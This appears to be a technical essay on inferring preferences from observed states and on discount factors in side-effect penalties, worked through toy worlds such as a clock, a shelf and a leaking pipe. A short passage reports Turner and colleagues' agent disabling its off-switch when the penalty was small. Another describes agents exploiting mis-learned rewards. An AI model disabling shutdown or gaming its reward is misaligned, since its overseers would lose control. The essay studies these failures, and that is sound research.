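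A small difference between the two discounts can have only a limited effect on the likelihood of s. With γ = 0.99 and g = 0.991, the probabilities that the two distributions of arrival times give to any set of times differ by at most 0.039. An error of up to that size can favour the plan Alice chose, and another can count against the plan she passed over, so the likelihood of s is at most about eight percentage points below its maximum. With γ = 0.9 and g = 0.99, the same argument gives no useful bound.

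Patient people may take a slow, safe route to s, even though an observer who comes early would have been more likely to see s if those people had gambled. In households, the opposite problem, where short-sighted people are observed late, is probably more common.

### People who choose imperfectly

All of this assumes that Alice always picks the best plan. A softmax Alice only tends to pick it, and if she discounts steeply, an advantage that lies far in the future will barely affect her choice.

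Suppose Alice stands at a fork and makes a single softmax choice between two roads, with γ = 0.5. She can't turn back or stop on the way. The first road has three stretches, which she occupies at steps 1, 2 and 3, before she reaches s at step 4 and stays there. The second road never leads to s. Only her choice is random, so anyone who looks at step 4 or later sees s exactly when she took the first road.

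Under the preservation reward, the road to s is worth γ⁴/(1 − γ) = 0.125 and the other road is worth 0, so Alice takes the road to s with probability 1/(1 + e^(−0.125)), or about 0.53. If the reward of 1 is on the first stretch instead, the road to s is worth γ = 0.5 and the probability rises to about 0.62. Someone who finds Alice in s should therefore think it slightly more likely that she liked the first stretch than that she likes being in s.

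| Where the reward of 1 is | Probability of s, γ = 0.5 | Probability of s, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| s only | 0.531 | 0.9986 |
| First stretch only | 0.622 | 0.711 |
| Every stretch and s | 0.731 | 0.9999 |

If people are patient enough, the first two rows swap places. Rewarding s becomes the better explanation once γ³ exceeds 1 − γ, at about γ = 0.68. But if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, rewarding the whole road beats rewarding s at every γ, although with patient people the difference is too small to matter. Setting the two discounts equal doesn't change the order. With g = γ = 0.5, the observer arrives at step 4 or later with probability 1/16, which scales down every figure in the middle column by the same factor.

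When rewards are bounded, the preservation reward may not be the most likely explanation of s, even in a world without noise where s is easy to keep. Allowing unlimited rewards changes this only in the limit. A reward of 10 in s raises the probability from 0.53 to 0.78, and a reward of 100 raises it above 0.9999. As the reward grows, the softmax Alice approaches an optimal planner. In the limit, the three results for perfect planners apply again, so no other reward can exceed the likelihood that the preservation reward approaches. At any finite size, an equal reward on the first stretch still has a slightly higher likelihood, because it approaches the same limit faster.

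It is doubtful that an observer should allow rewards that large, because they amount to assuming that Alice never makes a mistake, even when little is at stake. Shah and colleagues use a Gaussian prior, which makes such rewards less probable. They remark that the inferred reward will very likely rate the observed state highest, which fits their own model, where there is no discount. On this road, Alice spends one step in each stretch and at least one in s, so without a discount no stretch would get more weight than s.

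The remark fails when γ = 0.5. If every state has its own weight and the prior is the same for all the weights, the best estimate of the weight for each state on the road to s is proportional to the discounted time Alice spends in that state. This time is 0.5 for the first stretch and 0.125 for s, so the first stretch gets four times the weight of s. A robot that trusted the estimate and could find a way to stay on the first stretch would have a reason to leave s and go there.

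## Counterexamples from noise and short-sighted planning

Three small worlds show how the link between rewarding a state and seeing it can fail when planners are short-sighted. I made them up for this argument, but each resembles published examples and is simple enough to check by hand. The observer comes late, with g = 0.99 unless stated otherwise.

### Hold or maintain

In state s, Alice's antique clock is working and hangs in her hall. If she chooses "hold", it stays there, and with probability ε it breaks permanently before the next step. If she chooses "maintain", it spends one step in a workshop and then returns to s with certainty. Each service protects the clock only for that round trip, so Alice can avoid all risk only by sending it away every time it comes back.

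Under the preservation reward, the value v of being in s satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − ε)v if Alice always holds, because the clock survives to the next step with probability 1 − ε. If she always maintains, v = 1 + γ²v, because the next reward is certain but two steps away. Solving these gives

hold: 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

maintain: 1/(1 − γ²)

Alice therefore holds the clock whenever γ is below 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.8, holding is worth 3.57 and maintaining is worth 2.78. A held clock lasts ten steps on average and has about a 0.003% chance of lasting a hundred. Its long-run share of time in s is 0, compared with one half for a maintained clock.

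An observer with g = 0.8, who arrives on Alice's schedule, finds a working clock on the wall with probability 0.71 if Alice holds and 0.56 if she maintains. For a late observer with g = 0.99, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.50. Premise 4 therefore fails for the late observer, because Alice's best plan makes a working clock on the wall unlikely even though that is all she wants.

The failure needs both noise and short-sightedness. Without noise (ε = 0), holding is certain to keep the clock and is best at every discount factor γ. With noise but less discounting (ε = 0.1, γ = 0.95), maintaining is worth 10.26 and holding 6.90, so Alice maintains.

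Suppose Alice instead gets −1 for each step in which the clock is broken and 0 otherwise. Maintaining loses her no reward and holding loses her some, so she maintains at every γ above 0. This reward doesn't single out s, but it makes s more than five times as likely as the reward for s does. An observer who initially considers the two rewards equally likely and then finds the clock working on the wall should be about 85% confident that Alice is avoiding breakage.

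Penalising every departure from s equally doesn't help. A reward of 0 in s and −1 elsewhere is the preservation reward minus 1 at every step, which lowers the value of every plan by 1/(1 − γ) and leaves their order unchanged. At γ = 0.8, holding is still better than maintaining, with a value of −1.43 against −2.22. Penalising the workshop less than a broken clock can work. If the penalty for a step in the workshop is a fraction c of the penalty for a step with a broken clock, Alice maintains when c is below ε(1 + γ)/(1 − γ(1 − ε)), which is 0.64 at γ = 0.8 and 0.27 at γ = 0.5.

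The nearest published relative comes from Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*. Their agent should return to a good state again and again for ever. One action guarantees a visit every two steps. The other gives a visit at every step with probability α, and otherwise leads to a dead end. With a reward of 1 per visit, these are worth 1/(1 − γ²) and α/(1 − γ), so the agent gambles when α exceeds 1/(1 + γ). (Their caption gives the condition as α above ½ for any γ, but their own formula yields that only as γ approaches 1.)

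The gamble has been called "catastrophic myopic behavior", yet patience makes this agent more willing to gamble, because it takes the risk only once and the benefit lasts for ever. With α = 0.9, the gamble also raises the probability of finding the good state at a random late moment from ½ to 0.9. The example therefore doesn't refute premise 4, but it does show that making a state likely is a different goal from making sure never to lose it. People who care about an heirloom may well mean the second.

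### Reach or keep

Without noise, premise 4 holds at every γ as long as s describes the world completely. It can still fail if the observer sees only part of the state, so that two different situations both count as s.

Suppose Alice wants a shelf on the wall and gets a reward of 1 for each step it is up. She can tape it up, in which case it is up at step 1, falls at step 2 and breaks. Or she can drill holes and use screws, in which case it goes up at step 3 and stays. Nothing here is random. The tape is worth γ and the screws are worth

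γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵ + … = γ³/(1 − γ)

Alice chooses the tape when 1 − γ is greater than γ², that is, when γ is below about 0.618. At γ = 0.5, the tape is worth 0.5 and the screws 0.25. The late observer would find the shelf up with probability about 0.01 if Alice used tape and 0.97 if she used screws.

Premise 4 fails here for "the shelf is up" but holds for "the shelf is up on screws". If only a shelf on screws earned a reward, Alice would drill at every γ. Observers rarely have such a complete description. The features that make it possible to infer a reward from one state also group different situations together, and "shelves on the wall" would cover shelves put up with or without screws.

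When outcomes are random, the same choice is between a quick gamble and a slow but certain success. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) built a four-state world in which one action might reach the target at once but can fail permanently, while the other is sure to reach it after a random wait. Suppose the gamble succeeds with probability 0.9, and an agent that reaches the target can stay there and earn 1 per step. An agent with γ = 0.99 then gambles whenever the wait averages more than 11 steps.

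A simulated agent in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) shows such a threshold. It could collect a small reward at every step or give that up for larger rewards later. It always took the small reward when γ was 0.4 or less, earning 792 in total, and earned 33,000 when γ was 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it behaved erratically and sometimes switched between the two plans, because their discounted values were too close for it to tell apart reliably by random sampling with a cut-off of ten steps. A person near a threshold might be just as hard to predict.

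### Delayed damage

In the last world, the short-sighted planner is a robot whose reward already includes a penalty for harm. Its route crosses an irrigation pipe. Going round the pipe reduces its reward by 1 now. Driving over it avoids that loss but starts a leak, which does damage of 1 per step from step 3 on. The discounted total of that damage is γ³/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 when γ is below about 0.68, so the robot then drives over the pipe. At γ = 0.5, for example, the total is 0.25, even though the damage never ends.

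If the leak starts only with probability 0.2, the robot compares 1 with 0.2γ³/(1 − γ), and the threshold for γ rises to about 0.87. At γ = 0.8 the robot would avoid a certain leak but accept this risk. Accepting it avoids a loss of 1 but causes expected undiscounted damage of 19.6 over the first hundred steps.

Strictly speaking, premise 4 still holds, because an agent rewarded only for a dry garden, with no penalty for the detour, would go round at every γ above 0. Step 5 of the argument fails in the version that relies on a penalty, because the robot is penalised for changing the state and still changes it. If Alice was the driver, an observer who ignores her short-sightedness will also misread the wet garden, just as RLSP would misread a floor ruined by a slow leak.

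*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes how a penalty can miss delayed damage altogether. In its example, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. If the penalty at each step compares acting with doing nothing from then on, the agent receives no penalty when the vase lands, because the falling vase would have broken either way. Discounting does not cause this problem, so a more patient agent would also have it.

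### Lengthening the planning horizon

The obvious reply is that planners should be more patient. In all three worlds a high enough γ removes the failure, but the threshold depends on how rare or how slow the harm is:

| World | Case | Failure when γ is below |
|---|---|---|
| Hold or maintain | Breaks with probability 0.1 per step | 0.90 |
| Hold or maintain | Breaks with probability 0.01 per step | 0.99 |
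| Reach or keep | Screws take until step 3 | 0.62 |
| Reach or keep | Screws take until step 10 | 0.82 |
| Reach or keep | Screws take until step 100 | 0.97 |
| Delayed damage | Leak is certain | 0.68 |
| Delayed damage | Leak has probability 0.2 | 0.87 |
| Delayed damage | Leak has probability 0.01 | 0.99 |

No single γ below 1 is enough for every world. An agent with γ = 0.99 maintains a clock that breaks with probability 0.1 per step, but holds one that breaks with probability 0.005, and loses it after 200 steps on average. Alur and colleagues proved a much more general result. In their four-state world, for any discounted reward a designer picks, there are transition probabilities under which the agent's best plan is not the one most likely to reach the target. This holds even if the reward depends on the whole history, and they state that the proof adapts to the goal of avoiding a state.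 Long-run average reward doesn't have this limitation for either goal, provided the reward rule tracks whether the state has been reached.

A designer who knows the world can calculate a sufficient γ. Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, gives a bound of 1 − g/s, where g is the gap between the plans' long-run average rewards and s is the sum of their spreads. A plan's spread is the most that the choice of starting state can change its total reward, after subtracting the long-run average at each step. For hold or maintain with ε = 0.1, the gap is 0.5 and the spreads are 10 and 0.5, so the bound is 1 − 0.5/10.5, or about 0.95. The true threshold is 0.9, so a γ above the bound is high enough, but calculating the bound requires the breakage rate, which the designer may not know. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) raises the same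 problem with a small example in which γ has to exceed 10/11. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) proves that maximising discounted reward maximises the chance of completing a task if γ is large enough and the rewards are small enough, but someone still has to find suitable values.

Raising γ also has drawbacks. In one test by Turner and colleagues, an agent that had to learn its penalty from experience did best at a γ of about 0.996 and got worse closer to 1, because it needed more experience to learn the values. According to *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, a γ below the threshold is likely to help learning algorithms when rewards are sparse, and the preservation reward can be very sparse. One policy can also be optimal on several separate intervals of γ, according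 to the same survey, so a designer who sees good behaviour after raising γ a little can't assume that every higher value will also be fine.

Discounting can also favour a plan that is worse at late dates, however patient the agent is. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways to reach a target that the agent never leaves. One succeeds with probability 0.11 at every step. The other succeeds with probability 0.5 on the first step and 0.1 on each later step. With a reward of 1 per step in the target, the fast start is worth more at every γ, but from step 53 on the steady plan is more likely to have reached the target. This gap between discounted reward and the probability at a fixed late date is real, but an observer who cares about side effects can ignore it, because by then both plans have succeeded with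 probability above 0.997 and the steady plan's lead never reaches one in ten thousand.

In the clock and shelf worlds, changing how the planner discounts works better than making it more patient. The eventual discounting of Voloshin and colleagues discounts each visit to the good state by the number of earlier visits, and ignores the time between them. The trip to the workshop therefore doesn't lower the value of later visits. At γ = 0.8, maintaining is worth 5 and holding still is worth 3.57, and maintaining is worth more at every γ. The screws are also worth more than the tape, with a value of 1/(1 − γ) compared with 1.

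These are all choices about how to design a robot, but the designer can't choose Alice's γ. If she discounted steeply in the years before the robot arrived, the clock is already broken or the shelf has already fallen, and the robot can only try to account for her short-sightedness when it interprets what it finds.

### Charging the harm when the action is taken

If discounting shrinks a late penalty, a designer can apply the penalty earlier. In the pipe world, suppose the robot receives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ) as soon as it starts a leak, as though the damage began at once. If the leak is certain to happen, the robot goes round at every γ above 0. If the leak has probability 0.2, the expected penalty is 0.2/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 only when γ is above 0.8. This threshold is only a modest improvement on 0.87, because the penalty still discounts later damage relative to earlier damage.

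Adding up the damage without a discount removes the dependence on γ, but the designer must then choose how far ahead to count. With a window that ends at step 7, the expected damage is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which only equals the cost of the detour, so the window has to reach step 8 for the damage to exceed that cost. *Low impact agency* (2023) raises this problem for penalties that simulate the future, where the window must be long enough to include the delayed effects.

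The penalty can be much too small. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that can disable its off-switch, with shutdown due two steps later. A penalty that compares one action with one no-op is 1, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. A comparison with actual shutdown would give 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their default γ of 0.996. Their agent without a model of the future disabled the switch unless the penalty was so large that the agent would not finish other tasks. A version that simulated the consequences for several steps left the switch alone.

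For the clock, harm follows the action by only one step, so the result depends on the size of the charge. Suppose Alice still gets the preservation reward but is charged ε × L each time she holds, where L is the charge for a breakage. With ε = 0.1, L = 3 is enough to make her maintain at every γ. With ε = 0.001, L must be about 480. While the clock lasts, holding gives about twice as much reward per step as maintaining, so the rarer the breakage, the larger the charge needed to outweigh that gain. For the shelf, a charge of 0.3 for using tape is enough at every γ, provided somebody knows the tape will fail.

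Penalising an agent in advance for predicted harm can also remove its reason to prevent that harm. In another example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A penalty based on predicted effects applies when the agent opens the door, and is the same whether or not the agent then closes it. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If closing it takes any effort, the agent leaves it open. Reversing the penalty when the agent closes the door would restore the incentive, but the penalty would then have to track decreases in predicted harm as well as increases, and an agent might find ways to benefit by creating dangers and then removing them.

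### Rewarding a different state

Penalising only the broken clock solved the clock problem at every γ, and published penalties also use this idea. Krakovna et al. (2018) note that the undiscounted version of relative reachability penalises only irreversible transitions. Sending the clock to a workshop is reversible, so this penalty would leave Alice free to maintain it.

The solution depends on two features of this world. One is that a completely safe action exists. Suppose instead that Alice must either repair the clock or leave it alone. The repair breaks it at the next step with probability 0.1 but otherwise makes it safe for good. If she leaves it alone, it breaks at step 4 with probability 0.2. With a penalty of 1 for each step the clock is broken, she leaves it alone whenever 2γ³ < 1, which means γ below about 0.79, and so accepts twice the risk because the breakage would come later.

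*RECREG* (2026), which studies how to keep a learning agent out of unsafe states, removes this preference for later harm. It applies eventual discounting to the unsafe states, so the delay before the agent enters one doesn't affect the cost. Every safe history has a cost of 0, and every unsafe one has a cost of exactly 1/(1 − γ). Minimising the expected cost is then the same as minimising the probability of ever becoming unsafe, so Alice chooses the repair at every γ.

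The other feature is that the workshop always returns the clock. If the clock could stay there, an agent that only avoids breakage would have no reason to bring it home, and the observer might never see s. Rewarding workshop visits would be worse, since the agent would have a reason to leave the clock there forever. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies this kind of mistake, where a learned reward gives credit to a state for what it leads to. Even a slight error of this kind can cause severe misalignment when the states people value are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to revisit.

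In the shelf world, the better target is a shelf fixed with screws, and a single reward for reaching it would be enough. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a value of this form, with one reward at the first safe arrival in a target region. Discounting makes early arrival worth more but doesn't change which starting points can succeed. With this reward, using screws would be worth γ³ and using tape would be worth 0. If the reward were for first getting the shelf up by any means, tape would be worth γ and the agent would choose it at every γ, which is worse than the result under the original reward.

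A designer could penalise the cracked pipe instead of the wet garden. The crack appears at step 1, so the threshold falls from 0.68 to 0.5, or from 0.87 to 0.83 if the pipe cracks with probability 0.2. A heavier penalty on the crack would lower the threshold further. In all three worlds, though, choosing the better reward requires knowing how the harm comes about, whether through clocks wearing out on the wall, tape giving way or a cracked pipe leaking. Someone who sees only a working clock, a shelf or a dry garden cannot infer this from the state.

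## When an observed state says little about what people want

In the clock and shelf worlds, premise 4 failed because people rewarded for a state could make it unlikely. Premise 3 can also fail, because indifferent people sometimes wouldn't have broken a vase. The less likely they were to break it, the weaker the evidence an unbroken vase gives that people care about it.

### Chance

Suppose a vase survives each day with probability 0.99 if the people in the house care about it and 0.95 if they don't. An observer who finds it whole after one day should multiply the odds that they care by the likelihood ratio, 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence. If the vase is still whole after 100 days, the ratio is about 62, so an observer who started with even odds should be 98% confident that they care.

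Suppose cats and draughts cause nearly all the breakages, and the daily survival probabilities are 0.950 with care and 0.949 without. After a hundred days, the ratio of the survival probabilities is only about 1.11, which raises a 50% probability that people care about the vase to 53%. For the ratio to reach 62, the vase would have to survive for about 3,900 days. Even with care, the probability of it lasting that long is around 10⁻⁸⁷.

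Accidents that care can't prevent don't by themselves make a whole vase less informative. Let a be the daily probability of such an accident, and c the probability that careless people break a vase that has escaped accidents that day. The vase survives a day with probability 1 − a if people care and (1 − a)(1 − c) if they don't. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1/(1 − c), which doesn't depend on a. The evidence is weak in the second house because carelessness adds only about 0.1% to the daily risk, compared with 4% in the first.

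If a were 5% and c were 4%, a vase that was whole after 100 days would still give a ratio of about 59. But the probability that a cared-for vase lasts that long would fall from 0.37 in the first house to 0.006, so the observer would nearly always find a broken vase. A broken vase would favour indifference by a factor of only 1.006, compared with 1.57 in the first house. Accidents of this kind reduce the evidence mainly by making whole vases rare.

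When people repair things that keep getting disturbed, the repaired state gives only limited evidence of how much they care about it. Suppose slamming doors knock a straight picture crooked with probability 0.3 each day, whoever lives there. People who care more straighten a crooked picture with probability 0.8 per day, and people who care less do so with probability 0.4. In the long run, the picture is straight 73% of the time if the residents care more and 57% of the time if they care less. A straight picture is therefore only about 1.27 times as likely with residents who care more, whether they moved in last month or decades ago.

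Noise can also hide which outcome people wanted. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a slippery grid where a step to the right lands straight right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these landings, and another gives −1 for landing straight right and 2 for landing on either diagonal. Both average 1 for a step to the right. If the signs are reversed for steps to the left, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. On a grid where steps go where the agent intends, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second. A robot with steadier hands than Alice's has a similar problem, because it can choose between outcomes that she had to leave to chance.

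Skalse and Abate prove that whenever the transitions in two worlds differ at all, some reward fits the behaviour in one world perfectly and is as wrong in the other as their measure allows. This is a worst-case result. If the two worlds are nearly alike, the misleading reward needs very large values that nearly cancel, so a prior against large rewards offers some protection.

### Caring but short-sighted

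In the hold-or-maintain world, an Alice with γ = 0.8 leaves her clock on the wall until it breaks. An owner who didn't care about the clock and didn't want the bother of taking it to the workshop would do the same. At every date, the clock is equally likely to be working under either owner, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Watching Alice the whole time wouldn't distinguish her from the indifferent owner either, because they act the same way.

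An observer can also mistake impatience for a weak preference. Suppose Alice chooses between driving over the irrigation pipe, which would make it leak from step 3 on, and taking a detour that lowers her reward by 1. The discounted damage is 0.25 if each wet step lowers her reward by 1 and γ = 0.5, but also if each wet step lowers it by only 0.034 and γ = 0.9. A softmax Alice drives over the pipe about 68% of the time in both cases.

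An observer who wrongly assumes γ = 0.9 would therefore underestimate how much she minds a wet garden by a factor of 29. A robot with γ = 0.99 that plans with this estimate will accept a penalty of up to 3.3 for taking a detour to avoid the leak, whereas it would accept up to 97 if it used her true preference.

Skalse and Abate explain the general pattern with three states. An agent can go from the first state to the third directly or through the second. Suppose that, starting from any reward, we add γX for entering the second state and subtract X for leaving it one step later. For an agent that discounts by γ, the two changes cancel exactly, so its behaviour stays the same. For an agent that discounts by γ′, the value of the longer route changes by (γ − γ′)X, and a large enough X reverses its choice of route.

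The theorem built on this idea covers any two different discount factors, as long as actions affect what happens. How much it matters in practice depends on how large X can be. Moving from γ = 0.90 to γ′ = 0.91 changes the value by 10 if X is 1,000, but by only 0.01 if X is 1. The pipe example is more worrying because its rewards are small and ordinary.

Even a complete record of a person's behaviour does not determine their discount factor γ unless the observer restricts the possible rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 321 unknowns in γ, the rewards and the person's beliefs about transitions for a world with 10 states and 3 actions, where only 20 numbers describe behaviour. The survey also gives a reward that always fits a person who chooses actions by softmax, which is the logarithm of the probability with which they take each action. Every state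 then has a value of 0, so future states don't affect any choice and the reward fits perfectly at every γ.

That reward is absurd as an account of what someone wants, since it amounts to wanting to do whatever one usually does. RLSP excludes it by letting rewards depend only on features of the state. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), behaviour can determine a state-only reward up to a constant under a condition on the transitions, but this result assumes that the discount factor γ is known. The reward in the pipe example also depends only on the state, and the ambiguity there comes entirely from not knowing γ.

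*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that a person's behaviour determines how much better one plan is than another under their own discount factor and in the world they acted in. Comparing plans under a different discount factor, such as that of a robot more patient than Alice, generally requires further assumptions.

### Estimating patience as well as preferences

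The obvious response is to estimate γ along with the reward. *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Giwa and Lee, 2021) shows what can go wrong when γ is assumed instead. Its simulated agent had γ = 0.35 and chose a state with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 10. A learner that assumed γ = 0.9 inferred a reward of −0.1 for the chosen state and 0.5 for another state whose true reward was −8. It also inferred a different best action at the start.

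Giwa and Lee's algorithm then adjusted γ and the reward weights together by gradient ascent. In small simulated worlds, its estimates of γ were generally within 0.03 of the true value. In one grid with γ = 0.8, it estimated 0.79 from 150 recorded paths and 0.80 from 240. These results don't contradict the theorems, because Giwa and Lee restricted the reward to a weighted sum of given features, and their simulated agents discounted in the way the algorithm assumed. A robot that arrives in a house has much less data than the algorithm had, because it observes only one state.

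Another approach is to find something that changes the future without changing the present reward. Suppose Alice also comes to a second pipe, which would not leak until step 10 if she drove over it. The discounted damage from the second pipe is γ⁷ times that from the first, so it is 0.002 if γ = 0.5 and 0.12 if γ = 0.9. The short-sighted Alice therefore drives over the second pipe 73% of the time and the patient one 71%. The observer can now tell them apart in principle, but would need to see about 1,400 crossings before the difference reached two standard errors.

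*Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) finds that restrictions of this kind generally narrow γ to a finite set of values, not always to one. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2025) instead uses assumptions about the shape of the reward, such as that more of a good is always better. Such assumptions can sometimes determine γ even when the reward remains uncertain.

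Comparing people who discount the future differently might also help. If they share a reward and the observer knows their discount factors, the observer can infer the reward from their behaviour, up to a constant. But *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that when the discount factors are unknown, a simple extension of an existing method can return the useless answer that everyone has the same discount factor.

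People may not have a single γ to estimate. Behavioural research suggests that many discount hyperbolically, weighting a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives an example with rewards in three successive steps: −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 at the start, so the person buys the membership. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so they go home without exercising.

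A robot that later finds the unused membership card has evidence that the person made a plan and abandoned it. A model with a constant discount factor γ would have to treat the purchase as a mistake or as a liking for membership cards. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) describes a model that infers preferences, false beliefs and temptations together. A few actions often fit several explanations, and people asked to judge the same behaviour also offered a range of them. A robot that observes only one state may not be able to justify anything more specific than a range of explanations.

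### Means mistaken for ends

Unlike the accident-prone vase, packed boxes in Alice's living room the day before she moves are strong evidence that she wanted something, because someone had to pack them. But a wish to live elsewhere and a wish to live among boxes explain them equally well. RLSP's finite horizon rules out the first explanation, because Alice benefits from moving only after the robot arrives. A longer horizon would allow that explanation, but the robot would still need prior information that moving house is more common than wanting to live among boxes.

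*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* works out how much damage this confusion can do. Its example has three states and two actions, and the aim is to maximise the long-run average reward:

| State | True reward | Result of "move" | Result of "stay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Instrumental with probability ε, otherwise common | Common |
| Instrumental | −1 | Terminal | Instrumental |
| Terminal | M | Common | Common |

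M is large and ε is small. The best policy always moves and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is about 0.97 when M = 100 and ε = 0.01. The worst policy moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning −1 per step.

Suppose a designer or a learning algorithm wrongly gives the instrumental state a reward of M/20, which is 5 here. Staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while moving on appears to earn only about 1.03, because each visit to the terminal state leads back to a long wait in the common state. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Any reward above about 0.99 for the instrumental state would cause this, so an error of only about 2 is enough on a scale that runs to 100.

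*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* also shows how the error can arise from human choices. People often prefer a state because of what they expect to follow. A standard algorithm that models these preferences as comparisons of immediate reward only can learn each state's long-run value and use it as the reward. In the example with M = 100, the instrumental state then gets a reward about 97 above the common state and only 2 below the terminal one. The proof covers only this three-state world, but something similar happened in the arcade game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung.

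In the same world, it is also hard to infer what someone wants from a single state. Someone who follows the best policy spends 98% of the time in the common state, which they don't value, and about 1% in each of the others. Suppose an observer arrives late and finds them in the instrumental state. If they wanted to be there, they would by now be there almost all the time, so the observation favours this wrong conclusion by a factor of about 102. Only a prior that makes a liking for the instrumental state very improbable would correct the error.

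A robot that made this mistake about the boxes could keep Alice surrounded by them for as long as it could delay the van. In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) describes a method that learns immediate rewards and expected future rewards separately, but it needs people to compare sequences of events, and a single observed state doesn't contain those comparisons. He also recommends that a system keep learning about people's preferences while it acts, especially when a mistake would be serious. The robot could avoid its mistake by asking Alice what the boxes are for.

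### Oxygen and dust

The air would be about 21% oxygen whatever people wanted, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and RLSP would give oxygen a weight near zero, as it did with the far-away vase. The air suits people because their ancestors evolved in it. Human activity has raised the concentration of carbon dioxide by about half since before industrialisation, so an observer who assumed that people intend every result of their actions could wrongly conclude that they want more of it.

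A robot with a wrong model of the dynamics can infer preferences that the observed state doesn't support. Suppose a robot can tell dusty vases from clean ones but doesn't know that dust settles by itself. It might think that a vase has a 0.9 probability of being dusty if Alice likes dust and 0.01 otherwise. One dusty vase would then multiply the odds that she likes dust by 90, and the robot would have a reason to dirty the clean ones. With a correct model, the dusty vase is instead evidence that Alice doesn't mind dust. If an untouched vase is nearly certain to be dusty, and someone who minded would have left it dusty with probability 0.2, the odds that she doesn't mind rise about fivefold.

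A good reply to the oxygen objection is that the robot should leave the air alone even though it can't infer a preference. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the robot as uncertain as before. RLSP's weight of zero comes from a prior centred on zero, not from evidence that people are indifferent. If leaving the air alone loses 1 unit of utility and removing something people need loses 1,000, the robot should leave the air alone whenever the probability that people need it is above 0.1%.

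A prior centred on zero makes harm and benefit from a change equally likely, so this calculation requires a reason to expect more harm than benefit. For oxygen, the reason is that living things adapt to conditions that last for a very long time and tend to depend on them. Irreversibility is another reason, because a robot may be unable to undo a change but can still make it later if it waits.

Neither reason supports keeping everything as it is. Malaria has also lasted for a very long time, and people want to be rid of it. Dust is easy to remove and will come back by itself, so the robot loses little by cleaning one vase and seeing whether Alice objects. Waiting can also do harm, because a robot that guards the boxes until it is sure what Alice wants may make her miss the van.

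## Penalties based on what remains reachable, and their discount factor

Several of the best-known side-effect penalties measure which states the agent can still reach, and how quickly. This lets them quantify the difference between cleaning up dust, which comes back, and breaking a vase, which may never be whole again. In a noisy world, what they count as damage depends largely on their discount factor, γ_r.

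### From one state to many goals

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y. A state three certain steps away has reachability γ_r³, and a state the agent can never get to has reachability 0. With γ_r = 1, R is the highest probability of ever arriving, however long it takes.

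The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, which looks only at the baseline state s′:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

The penalty is 0 in the baseline state and 1 when the agent can never return to it. But a single irreversible act already brings the maximum penalty, so a robot that has permanently broken one vase can break ninety-nine more without increasing the penalty.

The Box experiment of Krakovna and colleagues shows the consequence. In a small gridworld, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, where it is stuck. A slightly longer path pushes it to the right, and the agent can push it back from there, but this leaves the agent on the other side of the box. Neither path allows an exact return to the starting state, so unreachability is 1 either way and the agent takes the short path. On a scale where 0 means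 the box ends up in the corner and 1 means the agent behaves as intended, this penalty scored 0 with all three baselines they tried. They tuned the penalty weight β over eight values from 0.1 to 300, but this could not help because β multiplies the same number on both paths.

Relative reachability compares the two states' access to every state y, and averages the losses over all |S| states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

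The term for y = s′ equals 1 − R(s; s′), so unreachability is one term of this sum. Pushing the box into the corner makes every state with the box elsewhere unreachable, while pushing it to the right makes far fewer states unreachable. With this measure, the agent took the longer path and scored close to 1.

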